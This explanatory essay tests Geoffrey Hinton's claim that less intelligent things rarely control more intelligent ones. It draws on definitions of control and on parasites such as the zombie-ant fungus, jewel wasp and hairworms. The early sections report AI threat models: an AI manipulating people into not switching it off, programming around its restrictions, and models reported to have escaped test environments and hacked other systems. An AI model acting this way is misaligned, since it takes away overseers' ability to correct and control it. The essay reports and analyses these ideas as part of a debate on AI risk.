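# Parasites, crops and pets as examples of less intelligent things steering more intelligent ones

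## The claim these examples are meant to answer

A common worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that humans will not be able to control machines more intelligent than themselves, because less intelligent things almost never control more intelligent ones. People who argue about AI bring up parasites, crops and pets as apparent exceptions. Some parasites change how their hosts behave, farmers have arranged their lives around wheat for thousands of years, and cat owners get up early to feed their cats.

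The best-known version of the worry comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his research on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. In May 2023, a day after he made headlines by leaving Google to speak openly about the technology's risks, he told CNN's Jake Tapper that "very few examples" exist of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to the CNN report, carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, Hinton was describing how an AI much smarter than people could escape their control. It would be very good at manipulation, having learned it from them, and would program its way around their restrictions.

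Hinton has repeated the remark for more than three years, but its strength has varied. Deseret News quoted "very few examples" again, from an interview he gave the radio programme The World that same day. But the journalist Ian Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, quoted him as saying "I don't know any examples". On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, Hinton said there were very few, according to HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years*. The exception he named was a mother and her baby, and by August 2025 he was calling that pair "the only model we have", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

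On the Big Technology podcast, Hinton made the question harder by asking for cases where "a much smarter thing" is under the control of a much less smart one. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero" (quoted in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*). Then in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton went back to the softer wording. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are "not many examples in nature". He also compared human supervision of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

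### The argument from human dominance

The remark supports one premise of an argument that was in circulation before 2023. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans dominate other species, including much stronger ones, because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems may become more intelligent than humans.
3. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
4. So humans may lose control of AI systems, and may end up depending on them as other animals now depend on humans.

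Writers often use tigers to illustrate the premise about dominance. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, among many others, the statement that humans control tigers "not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter". In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks adds that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on people. He cites another wording of Hinton's claim ("not a good track record") to explain why people could do little to contain a highly intelligent AI that pursued selfish goals.

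Joe Carlsmith is more careful with the comparison. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he writes that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should think hard before building humans, and that humans should be just as cautious about building agents more intelligent than themselves. But people control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution. Carlsmith also warns that the comparison might mislead because technology, culture and economic exchange helped to make humans dominant. If humans became dominant by pooling what millions of them had learned, then the comparison might hold for a large population of machines that pool their learning, but not for one clever machine. Hinton describes something similar in the podcast interview, where he says that copies of one AI can each learn from different data and then share the changes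 among themselves.

Hinton usually says that the more intelligent side would take control from the less intelligent one by persuasion. On the StarTalk podcast, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he asked the hosts to imagine working for a class of three-year-olds who are in charge. An adult who wanted control would get it almost at once by promising the children free candy for a week in exchange for their votes. He argued that an AI that could only talk could likewise persuade people not to turn it off.

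The four steps describe what a more intelligent system could do, but not why it would want to. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised this objection in 2023. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he said he completely disagreed that machines would dominate humans "simply because they are smarter". Fuller versions of the argument add premises about goals. For example, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a version that includes a separate claim that training will generally leave AI systems with goals other than the intended ones, before considering whether such systems could take control of the future.

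In a September 2026 interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton said that an AI much smarter than people will often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". His explanation does not require the AI to want power. He did not claim that more intelligence always makes matters worse. In his example, someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent decides to get rid of people, but a really smart one works out that this is probably not what the person meant.

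The dispute over goals does not affect the third premise, which is about rarity. The examples of viruses, crops and pets are meant to challenge that premise.

### People who reply with non-human cases

The plainest reply of this kind came from Rachel Withers, in one of two letters to the Guardian responding to the BBC interview (Withers and Burt, 2025, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). She found it strange that Hinton could cite only the mother and baby. She pointed to theorists such as Bruno Latour and Jane Bennett, who in her account show that non-human drivers, many of them "seemingly pretty dumb", continually regulate human behaviour. Her example was coronaviruses. She did not explain how they regulate behaviour, but the Covid-19 lockdowns were a recent memory.

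Withers called the barely regulated rise of AI scary and advised people to admit how little they control. On her reading, the virus is, if anything, a further reason for Hinton's worry, because people who cannot keep a virus from changing how they live have less control than they thought.

George Burt, in the other letter, offered slavery and political oppression as examples. He argued that any difference in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed is irrelevant to whether oppression succeeds. LeCun had made a similar point about politics and business, where in his view the most dominating people are "definitely not the smartest". Both are right that force, law, money and numbers can put one group of people over another. But the people on the two sides are roughly equal in intelligence, so these cases are weak evidence about a wide gap. Hinton's podcast wording, "much smarter", excludes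 them but does not exclude a virus or a grass. Whatever their other faults, the non-human examples deserve more attention than the human ones because the gap in intelligence is very wide.

These examples have received little serious attention, and pets come up mostly as a joke. StarTalk's host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, told Hinton he knew he was smarter than a cat because he does not chase laser dots. The comedian Chuck Nice suggested that cats only play dumb so they can do what they want, and the third host, Gary O'Reilly, added, "You get gamed." *Humor?*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, proposes cats as a model for getting AI to care about people, with a brain parasite possibly playing a part.

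The bolder claims about wheat and parasites come from writing that isn't about AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated humans, and The Prompt repeats the claim in asking whether farming made human lives better. An article in Scientific American makes a point about free will by describing *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, as an organism that "takes over the brain of its host". Most of the replies to Hinton that use these cases are informal remarks, and the biology behind the cases is much stronger than the arguments people have made from it.

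### What one case can refute

"Less intelligent things never control more intelligent ones" is a universal claim, so a single real exception refutes it. Kantrowitz's "Zero" is such a claim. Hinton's "I don't know any examples" is slightly different because it describes what he knows, and telling him of one example would be enough to correct it. But "very few" and "not many" already allow for exceptions. If the coronavirus really does control people, Hinton could add it to the mother and baby and still say there are very few examples.

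To refute "rarely", a critic needs a rough estimate of the share of pairs in which the less intelligent thing controls the more intelligent one, out of all the pairs in which the two affect each other. None of the letters, jokes and posts attempts this, and the answer would depend heavily on the method of counting. Parasites are extremely common, so if every parasite that changes its host's behaviour counts as a controller, "very few" is probably false. If a controller has to direct most of what the other party does, even when that party resists, there may be no examples. The disagreement over how many examples exist is therefore largely about what "control" means.

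Refuting "rarely" would not be enough to show that people can control AI. The example of a fungus steering an ant helps an engineer only if the engineer can do something similar to a machine. An example can also be useful as a mechanism to copy. Hinton uses the mother and baby this way when he proposes building "maternal instincts" into AI, but Withers did not suggest imitating a coronavirus.

The same caution applies to Hinton's side. A poor track record in nature does not establish that people will fail, because no animal in that record designed and trained the creature it hoped to control. Carlsmith makes this point about the chimpanzees, and Hinton seems to accept a version of it. In August 2026 he said that people will not keep control by "just outthinking" such systems, but that they might manage to make them benevolent "because we're still in control" (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, CNN).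 His hope depends on a feature that the natural cases lack, so it is hard to see how counting them could settle the matter.

### What "less intelligent" means

In this debate, "less intelligent" means less able to model the world, plan and learn. Hinton rarely defines the term, and some of his critics think this is the first problem with his argument. When Leslie put the remark to David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, Krakauer replied that Hinton had not defined his terms. He compared calling a machine more intelligent than a person to calling a car a faster runner, since a car is faster on an even surface but cannot climb stairs.

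*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a related objection. It argues against the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings on one scale from less to more intelligent. An AI system could have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look obvious to a person, and a high IQ test score would not prove broad ability.

These complaints about the word are fair, but they weaken the worry less than Krakauer supposed. Control depends on particular abilities, not on an overall ranking. A system can be good at predicting what the other party will do, getting past barriers and persuading people, even if it has odd weaknesses elsewhere. In 2023 Krakauer compared the danger of such systems to that of junk mail. Egan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped from closed test environments and hacked into other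 systems.

The definition fits some of the proposed counterexamples much better than others. A cat learns and anticipates, so calling it less intelligent than its owner is roughly like calling a child less intelligent than an adult. A fungus or a wheat plant has no nervous system. It responds to its surroundings, sometimes in complex ways, but nobody has shown that a fungus predicts what an ant will do or that wheat has a plan for the farmer. A virus is not even a cell. Fungi, wheat and viruses are less intelligent than a person only in the sense that they have no intelligence at all.

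A defender of Hinton could reject these cases because his own comparisons, with the five-year-old, the kindergarten and the baby, all involve two minds, and perhaps he only ever meant minds. But his words were "thing" and "system", which are broad enough to include a parasite. If the parasite counts, it supports a more surprising point than the cat does, namely that something with no intelligence at all may be able to steer an intelligent creature. However, including the parasite makes it hard to exclude rivers and bad weather, which also change what people do, though hardly anyone would say that the rain controls them.

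## Control, influence, manipulation and mutual benefit

Rain sends people indoors but does not control them, and explaining why requires a definition of control. Most existing definitions serve narrower purposes, such as commanding an army or running a chemical plant. Two broader ones suit parasites, crops and pets. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed one while writing about free will, and a group of AI risk researchers published the other in 2026.

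### Causing and controlling

Dennett wanted to show that people can be in charge of what they do even if everything they do has causes. In *Elbow Room* (1984), according to Danny Reviews, he blames most of the fuss about free will on "bogeymen", imaginary powers that supposedly interfere with people's choices. To get rid of them he had to say what control is. Roughly, A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone with a radio transmitter controls a model aeroplane if they can make it climb, turn or land as they choose, even if they can't make it do things model aeroplanes don't normally do.

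On this definition, a controller must have wants and a choice of outcomes. A stone that holds a door shut has neither. Dennett adds that a controller needs feedback, meaning information about what the controlled thing is doing, so he denies that the past controls anybody. Past events caused the present, but no information travels back to them, so they can't correct what a person is doing now.

"Causation and control are not the same thing," writes Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, where his examples are remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land somewhere, but if the wind pushes it sideways the gunner can do nothing about it. A drone pilot sees the drift and steers back. (A gunner who watches each shell land and adjusts the next shot does control where the shells fall, but over a series of shots and not within one flight.)

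*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, a 2014 paper, quotes the physicist George Ellis's point that in a feedback loop the goal determines the outcome, whatever the starting conditions. The paper represents perfect control as a function T, where T(s) = C* for every possible starting state s, and C* is the desired state. It calls this "conforming" and contrasts it with "culling", which sends every undesired state to a dead state instead. A gardener who wants a bed of straight plants can conform them by tying each crooked stem to a stake, which changes how they grow, or cull them by pulling up the crooked ones, which leaves the growth of the rest unchanged.

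No real controller is perfect, so it helps to be able to measure control. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) proposes measuring it by the rate of success across many varied circumstances. Frankie, his example of a man without control, is a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended the home run and caused it, but he could not do it again if the ball came in an inch higher. Bill, who throws darts, has some control. In 100 attempts he hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his percentage of control depends on how exact a result he wants. When someone says that a parasite or a pet controls a person, it helps to know what result they have in mind and how often it comes about.

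### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that most writing about losing control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, such as the sun rising, and success can't come from luck, as in winning the lottery.

They list four requirements, which a delivery company can illustrate:

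- **Goal-setting.** The company must be able to choose goals and replace them when they fail, for example by sending parcels another way when snow closes a road.
- **A control loop.** It must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** It must have enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- **Goal alignment.** Its drivers have goals of their own, and those goals must fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant if the driver practises after work.

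Both definitions involve feedback, since a control loop is a feedback loop. But Dennett treats control as a relation between two things, while Chin and colleagues treat it as a property of one party, who is "in control" if they can get what they want. By their definition, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook is not fully in control of dinner. People could also lose control without anything else gaining it, and Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below the level of superintelligence can bring this about.

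Dennett's relation fits Hinton's remark better, because the remark is about one thing controlling another. But the four requirements explain how such a relation works, and they are easier to check than whether the controller wants something. On a definition that combines the two, one thing controls another when it has a goal for how the other behaves, reliably brings that behaviour about, and corrects departures from it. Influence only requires that one thing make a difference to what another does, with or without a goal or correction.

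Looser definitions of control can include too much. The blogger tsvibt (2022) tried several and noticed that, under some of them, any message that changes a person's beliefs controls that person. The same post gives an example of influence that falls short of control. If a thermostat is set to 90°F and someone switches on a window air conditioner, the furnace has to work harder but the room still gets hot, so the air conditioner affects the furnace with almost no control over the temperature.

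Influence can also look like guidance. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile uses polarised light in the sky to keep its course. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes the light as directing the beetle, and adds that we need not attribute desires to the light. The light influences the beetle, but the beetle corrects its own course, and the light would be the same if the beetle walked in circles.

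Control can run in both directions. Principia Cybernetica's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* defines control as receiving reports from a system and sending it commands, as a driver does with a car. A companion page argues that this relation is lopsided, because the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. Chin and colleagues suspect that labeling one party the controller and the other the controlled assumes a lopsidedness that may not exist. Both views can be right if each goal is considered separately. For example, a parent may control when a child goes to bed while the child controls when the parent gets up.

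### How much variety a controller needs

The law of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 he argued that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

Suppose a house has to stay between 18°C and 22°C while the temperature outside ranges from −10°C to 22°C. Each kilowatt of heating keeps the house 4 degrees warmer than the air outside. A heater with four settings (0, 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts) can keep the house warm enough as long as the outside temperature is at least 6°C, because 6 + (3 × 4) = 18. When it is −10°C outside, the house falls to 2°C even with the heater on its highest setting.

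More power alone does not solve the problem. Give the heater settings of 0, 2, 4 and 6 kilowatts, and the house stays at 14°C in the blizzard. But each step now changes the temperature by 8 degrees, so on some days one setting is too cold and the next is too hot, and the house drifts anywhere between 14°C and 22°C. The general rule for a case like this is:

range of outcomes ≥ range of disturbances ÷ number of responses

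The disturbances span 32 degrees, so four settings cannot keep the house within a range narrower than 8 degrees. Keeping it within 4 degrees takes eight settings, from 0 to 7 kilowatts. Chin and colleagues point out that timing matters too, since a thermostat that read the temperature once a year would be useless even with a good heater. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so a powerful heater that never runs at full power counts as a weak one for this purpose.

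The law seems to support Hinton, because an intelligent creature can do many things and a simple controller has few responses to them. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett made a related point using the engineering term "degrees of freedom", which means the separate ways something can move or vary. A robot arm might have one or five, and a controller has to manage each. Dennett said a person has millions, because people can also choose what to think about.

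A controller has to match only the variation that threatens its own goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog and does not direct every sheep. A fence blocks many routes out of the field without making any decisions, which leaves the shepherd fewer disturbances to deal with. A simple thing could therefore control a much cleverer one if the simple thing needed only one kind of behaviour and the cleverer one had few ways to do anything else. Control becomes harder when the controlled party can invent new ways out, which people do much more readily than sheep, who rarely learn to open gates.

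### Who gains, and who is manipulated

Biologists describe relations between species more in terms of gains and losses than of steering. A gain means more survival or reproduction, not more comfort or happiness, so a species can gain while its members live worse lives.

| Relation | One species | The other species | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitism | Gains | Loses | A tapeworm and the dog it lives in |
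| Mutualism | Gains | Gains | A bee and the flower it pollinates |
| Commensalism | Gains | Neither gains nor loses | A barnacle and the whale it rides on |

Whether a relationship counts as mutual benefit or parasitism depends on the balance of gains and losses, which can shift. Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, which benefits both, but they sometimes eat healthy mucus too. If they did that often enough, the relationship would become parasitism.

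The table does not show which species steers the other. A tapeworm can live off a dog's food without changing where the dog goes, while a flower changes where a bee goes and both benefit. Biologists call a change in a host's behaviour "host manipulation" if a parasite causes it and it helps the parasite reproduce or spread. A sick animal that lies still because it is weak counts only if lying still helps the parasite. Unlike manipulation in the everyday sense, host manipulation requires no plan or deceit.

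In a 1978 essay on animal signals, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs extended the idea to animals that never enter each other's bodies. They argued that a signal is better seen as a way for one animal to exploit another's muscles. Many students of animal behaviour had instead treated signals as a way of passing on information, to the advantage of both sides. A male cricket, for example, gets a female to his burrow by singing, and she does the walking. Natural selection favours singers whose songs bring females, whatever information the songs carry. It also favours listeners who resist signals when responding would do them too much harm, so each side may evolve to counter the other.

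Dawkins later built this into his theory of the extended phenotype, which treats an animal's effects on another animal's behaviour as effects of the first animal's genes. The essay separates manipulation from harm. The female cricket may gain a good mate by walking to the song, whereas a small fish that swims towards an anglerfish's lure gets eaten. In each case one animal uses the other's senses and muscles to get a result, sometimes to the benefit of both. Whether this is control depends on what happens when the other animal does something else.

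### Five questions

These ideas yield five questions to ask of any supposed case of control.

1. **Is there a goal?** Both definitions require one. Without a goal there is no such thing as behaviour that departs from it.
2. **Is there feedback?** The controller must respond to what the other thing actually does.
3. **How wide is the range of behaviour steered?** Dennett's controller can choose among the normal states of the thing it controls. Something that can produce only one of those states has much less control.
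4. **Does the steering survive resistance?** This is where requisite variety and Shepherd's success rate come in.
5. **Who benefits?** The answer sorts parasitism from mutualism, but it does not decide whether there is control. A teacher can control a class for the pupils' good.

A case with no goal or no feedback is influence at most. The answers about range and resistance show how much control there is. A thermostat, the weather and a driver give very different results:

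| | Thermostat and room | Weather and people | Driver and car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes, but a person chose it | No | Yes |
| Feedback | Yes | No | Yes |
| Range | One variable, temperature | Very wide effects, none of them chosen | Most of what the car can do |
| Resistance | Copes with cold up to the heater's limit | Makes no adjustment if people ignore it | Copes with hills, bends and crosswinds |
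| Who benefits | The people in the room | Sometimes people, sometimes nobody | The driver |

The weather has by far the largest effect on people's lives, but it still fails the test for control because it does not respond to what they do. A storm does not blow harder if people fail to stay at home. In *Agency*, the philosopher David Weissman calls fire and wind "controlling", though he says that they lack intention. In the stricter sense they only influence people, as do the rivers and bad weather that looked so hard to exclude. The size of something's effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it is in control, so the amount of the world's farmland planted with wheat is weak evidence that wheat controls people.

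The clearest case of control is a driver, who does not know in advance every turn of the wheel but knows that they will respond properly to whatever comes up. "Control doesn't get any more real than that," Dennett (2017) writes in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, answering Harris's claim that people who don't know what they will do next are not in control. Dennett contrasts this competence with a mechanical doll that plays bridge by always putting down its highest card. The doll will sometimes make the right play, but it would have made the same play whatever the other players had done.

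A car, however, has no preference about where it goes, and hills and crosswinds don't resist the driver on purpose. A contributor to Closed Loop, a publication about people as control systems, notes that a hammer can be controlled without conflict because it has no wants, while treating a son or daughter the same way is likely to cause conflict. A host, a farmer and a cat owner are more like the child than the hammer, since each has goals that may conflict with those of the supposed controller. The question about resistance is a much harder test when the thing being steered can push back on purpose.

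### Can anything have a goal?

Chin and colleagues hold that the thermostat does not set its own goals. A person sets the temperature, and the thermostat is part of the system that person uses to reach it. But the thermostat does behave as if it wanted the room to be warm. Critics may say that if this is enough for a goal, then anything can have one, and asking about goals is a waste of time.

Dennett himself did a lot to encourage this objection. His "intentional stance" means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Chin and colleagues cite the idea and accept goals that observers infer from behaviour. For example, mathematics seems to pursue mathematical truths, although the field never chose to. A controller doesn't have to be conscious either. The National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) argues that nonconscious processes can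 support a robust form of control, even in people.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* prefers to allow talk of an animal's goals only when it shows patterns that a chemical account would miss. For example, an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and "it wants food" covers them all, while no single chemical explanation does. This standard is a good reply to the charge that any description is allowed. The paper also considers the looser view that people may describe an animal however they like, but notes that this would allow talk of a thermostat's goals too, and that it infuriates some people.

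This suggests a test: a goal is worth ascribing when the same result keeps coming about by different routes. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a similar test for human actions, which is that the person would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. A driver passes easily, because they find another way to the same place when a road is closed. A thermostat barely passes, because it can only switch the heating on and off. The weather fails, because forecasters predict a storm from pressure and temperature, and adding that it wants to reach the coast would not improve the forecast.

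If we accepted ascribed goals, the thermostat would control the room in its own right, and a parasite could no longer be excluded for lacking a mind. We would still have to decide whether the goal belonged to the parasite, its genes or natural selection. Goals would also be less useful for distinguishing control from influence, so the distinction would depend more on feedback, range and resistance. For example, to control an ant, a fungus with an ascribed goal would still need to correct the ant when it wandered off.

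A critic who credits a fungus with a goal in order to refute Hinton must apply the same standard to machines, and so cannot dismiss the danger from AI on the ground that a machine doesn't really want anything. Chin and colleagues treat an AI system as able to set goals if it shows enough goal-directed behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, advises them to stop arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents" at all.

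## Parasites that change the behaviour of insects, snails and fish

The zombie ant fungus, *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, is the most famous of these parasites and one of the best studied. It is a group of closely related species that infect carpenter ants. An infected ant leaves its nest, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there. A stalk then grows out of the ant's head and sheds spores onto the ground below, where other ants pick them up. The ant has to die outside the nest because ants quickly remove dead nestmates, which would leave the stalk no time to grow.

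### How an ant ends up on a leaf

Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected ants in a rainforest in Thailand. The ants nest about 20 metres up in the dry canopy, but the infected ones die on saplings about 25 centimetres above the soil, where the damp air suits the fungus. They get there in stages:

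1. A spore sticks to an ant that is out foraging. The fungus bores through the ant's outer skeleton and multiplies inside its body.
2. The ant leaves the colony and wanders alone over low plants, apparently at random. Healthy ants of this species rarely come down, and they keep to trails when they do.
3. Convulsions shake the ant's whole body and often throw it to the ground. It climbs another small plant and may fall again, so it doesn't get back to the canopy.
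4. Around noon it bites into a vein on the underside of a leaf. Its jaw muscles have wasted, and its jaws stay locked on the leaf after it dies.
5. Two or three days later fungal threads break out of the body, and eventually the stalk appears.

For comparison, Hughes and colleagues took 13 healthy ants off a trail and put them on the ground. A spider ate one, and the rest climbed back towards the canopy, typically in about half an hour. They found no support for the idea that infected ants measure their height above the ground. An ant that keeps falling off plants and climbing again will stay low without measuring anything. The timing of the bite is harder to explain, but the trigger may be the position of the sun or the heat and humidity that go with it.

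Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, found fungal cells throughout the bodies of ants that had just locked their jaws, but none in their brains. The cells had invaded the muscle fibres and formed networks around the muscles. According to Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, a machine cut the tissue into 50-nanometre slices and photographed each one, and a deep-learning program then distinguished the fungal cells from the ant's own. The team also infected some ants with an ordinary insect-killing fungus, to separate the effects of this parasite from those of fungal disease in general.

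David Hughes, the senior author, compared the fungus to a puppeteer pulling a marionette's strings, but the images show only where the fungus is. Fredericksen and colleagues suggest that the fungus may use the networks to feed, which might in turn help it manipulate the ant. Hughes also pointed to earlier work suggesting that the fungus alters the brain chemically from outside, and he suspected that an intact brain keeps the ant alive until it bites.

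The best recent evidence comes from *The First of Us* (Beckerson, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which identified a small protein whose gene becomes far more active in the fungus while infected ants are climbing. The researchers first tested the protein in a laboratory worm, where it bound to a protein in the nerve cells, and then injected it into healthy ants. The injected ants spent more time near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels insects. They also touched other ants with their antennae less often and huddled less with their nestmates. This is the first *Ophiocordyceps* molecule linked to part of the zombie behaviour, the early stage when the ant loses touch with its colony, but it does not explain the bite.

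There are probably many more such molecules. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, a 2025 review, reports computer predictions that 16 fungal proteins and peptides could attach to 33 kinds of receptor in the ant, including some for dopamine, serotonin and light. If even a few of these predictions are right, the fungus acts more like a drug with many side effects than like a puppeteer, and several of those effects happen to get the ant onto a leaf.

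### A wasp that walks a cockroach to its nest

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, injects venom into its host's brain. The female needs a live cockroach for her larva to eat, and the cockroach is bigger than she is. Most wasps of this type paralyse their hosts completely, but *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* points out that a jewel wasp that did so would have to carry the cockroach to her burrow. Her venom instead leaves the cockroach able to walk but with little drive to do so.

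The jewel wasp stings a cockroach twice. *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* reports that the first sting paralyses the cockroach's front legs for three to five minutes, which gives the wasp time to push her stinger through its neck and into its head. About 80 per cent of the venom that reaches the head goes into the brain, mostly in and around the central complex, a region that helps to start and regulate walking. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then becomes sluggish for five to seven days. It can still fly, swim and turn over when it is on its back, but it rarely starts walking or runs from danger.

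The wasp breaks off the cockroach's antennae, drinks from the stumps and pulls the cockroach to the nest by one of them. She lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance with leaves and pebbles. About three days later the larva hatches and bites through the cockroach's skin. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* notes that the cockroach does not react to the breaking of its antennae or to the larva.

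Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior through downmodulation of brain central complex*, put electrodes into the central complex and injected venom there. Nerve activity dropped for about ten minutes, rebounded for up to 25 minutes and then stayed low for the rest of the two-hour recording. Salt water had no such effect. In cockroaches stung by a wasp a few hours earlier, fewer signals travelled from the head towards the nerve circuits that drive the legs, so the legs still work but rarely receive the command to walk.

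Nobody yet knows why the sluggishness lasts for days. In *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa*, Borbor, Nordio and Libersat (2025) let wasps sting the same cockroaches again after six hours, a day or a month. Even after a month, the second sting set off less grooming than the first. A drug that activates one type of dopamine receptor still worked normally on cockroaches that had recovered for a month, so lasting damage to that receptor is not the cause.

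### Worms that need to get back to water

Hairworms mate in water but grow up inside land insects. Their larvae get into young water insects, which later grow wings and carry the larvae ashore, where a cricket may eat both. Once the worm is mature, the cricket enters water and the worm wriggles out, which the cricket can survive.

Hairworms seem to remove a cricket's usual reluctance to enter water, without making it thirsty or guiding it to the water. *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared infected crickets with thirsty ones in a Y-shaped maze that had water at the end of one arm. Neither group headed for the water from a metre away. When they happened to reach it, both were more likely than healthy, well-watered crickets to interact with it, but thirsty crickets dipped their heads in while infected ones went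 right in. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins in the crickets' blood, and thirst changed the levels of 17 others.

Infected praying mantises find water from a distance. Light reflected off water is horizontally polarised, meaning that it vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction, and infected mantises move towards such light. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (Sawada, Sato and colleagues, 2024) reports that this polarisation averaged 38 per cent for permanent pools and 13 per cent for pools that dry up, which would kill the worms' young. In a greenhouse, infected mantises mostly jumped into the pools with stronger polarisation. On this evidence, the attraction seems to help the worms by steering mantises towards permanent water.

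Asphalt also polarises the light it reflects, by an average of 30 per cent. At sites in Taiwan and Japan, more than 80 per cent of the mantises on asphalt roads carried hairworms, compared with under 20 per cent of those in the trees nearby. On one stretch of about 500 metres in Osaka, the researchers found more than 100 dead worms in each of two years. The worm's influence depends on a cue that used to indicate water, so an infected mantis will also walk onto a road that gives the same cue.

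Researchers still dispute how a worm could change what a mantis finds attractive. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, described a study that matched more than 1,400 hairworm genes to mantis genes and concluded that the worms had acquired them from their hosts. Étienne Danchin, a biologist outside the team, told Scientific American that some of the genes might be contamination from mantis tissue, and that researchers first needed to find them in the worm's own genome.

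Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, studied earwigs infected by a nematode that has to leave its host in water or on wet ground. Only six earwig genes changed their activity markedly between early and late infection, but 233 did between late infection and the worm's emergence in water. Genes for secretion became more active in the worm as it emerged, which would fit the worm sending a chemical signal to the earwig. The study had three or four animals per stage, so it can only suggest candidate genes, and some of the changes may result from entering the water rather than cause it.

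### A virus gene and a climbing caterpillar

Baculoviruses infect caterpillars that eat contaminated leaves. One viral gene, *egt*, codes for an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone. Caterpillars normally stop eating when they moult, so an infected one keeps eating, grows larger than usual and produces more virus. Spongy moth caterpillars normally hide by day and feed at night, but infected ones climb to the treetops and die there. *Baculoviruses* describes how other viral enzymes then liquefy the body, and virus falls onto the leaves below.

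*Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the *egt* gene from the spongy moth virus. The deletion disrupted the climbing of infected caterpillars, and putting the gene back restored it. This is among the field's most direct evidence that a single gene in a virus can affect where an animal goes to die.

The viral gene *egt* may contribute to climbing only indirectly, however. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* found that the gene delays death in another caterpillar, the beet armyworm. Beet armyworms infected with virus that lacks *egt* die before the stage at which they would have climbed, so in this species the gene may simply keep the caterpillar alive long enough for something else to make it climb. In some other pairs of virus and caterpillar, the gene has no effect on climbing. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025),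 in *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling*, link the climbing to a hormone that regulates the insect's use of fat. Like the jewel wasp's venom, the virus works through chemistry that its host already has.

### Fish that birds find easy to catch

A change in a host's behaviour helps a parasite only if it leads to more parasites, and few researchers have tested this outdoors. Lafferty and Morris did so in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation* (1996), using the flatworm *Euhaplorchis californiensis*. The worm lives first in a marsh snail, then on the brain of a killifish and finally in a bird that eats the fish. A single fish may carry more than a thousand worms.

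Lafferty and Morris watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected fish in an aquarium for half an hour each, without knowing which were infected. Infected fish surfaced, jerked, shimmied or did something else conspicuous 21 times on average, compared with about 5 times for uninfected fish. More heavily infected fish did these things more often.

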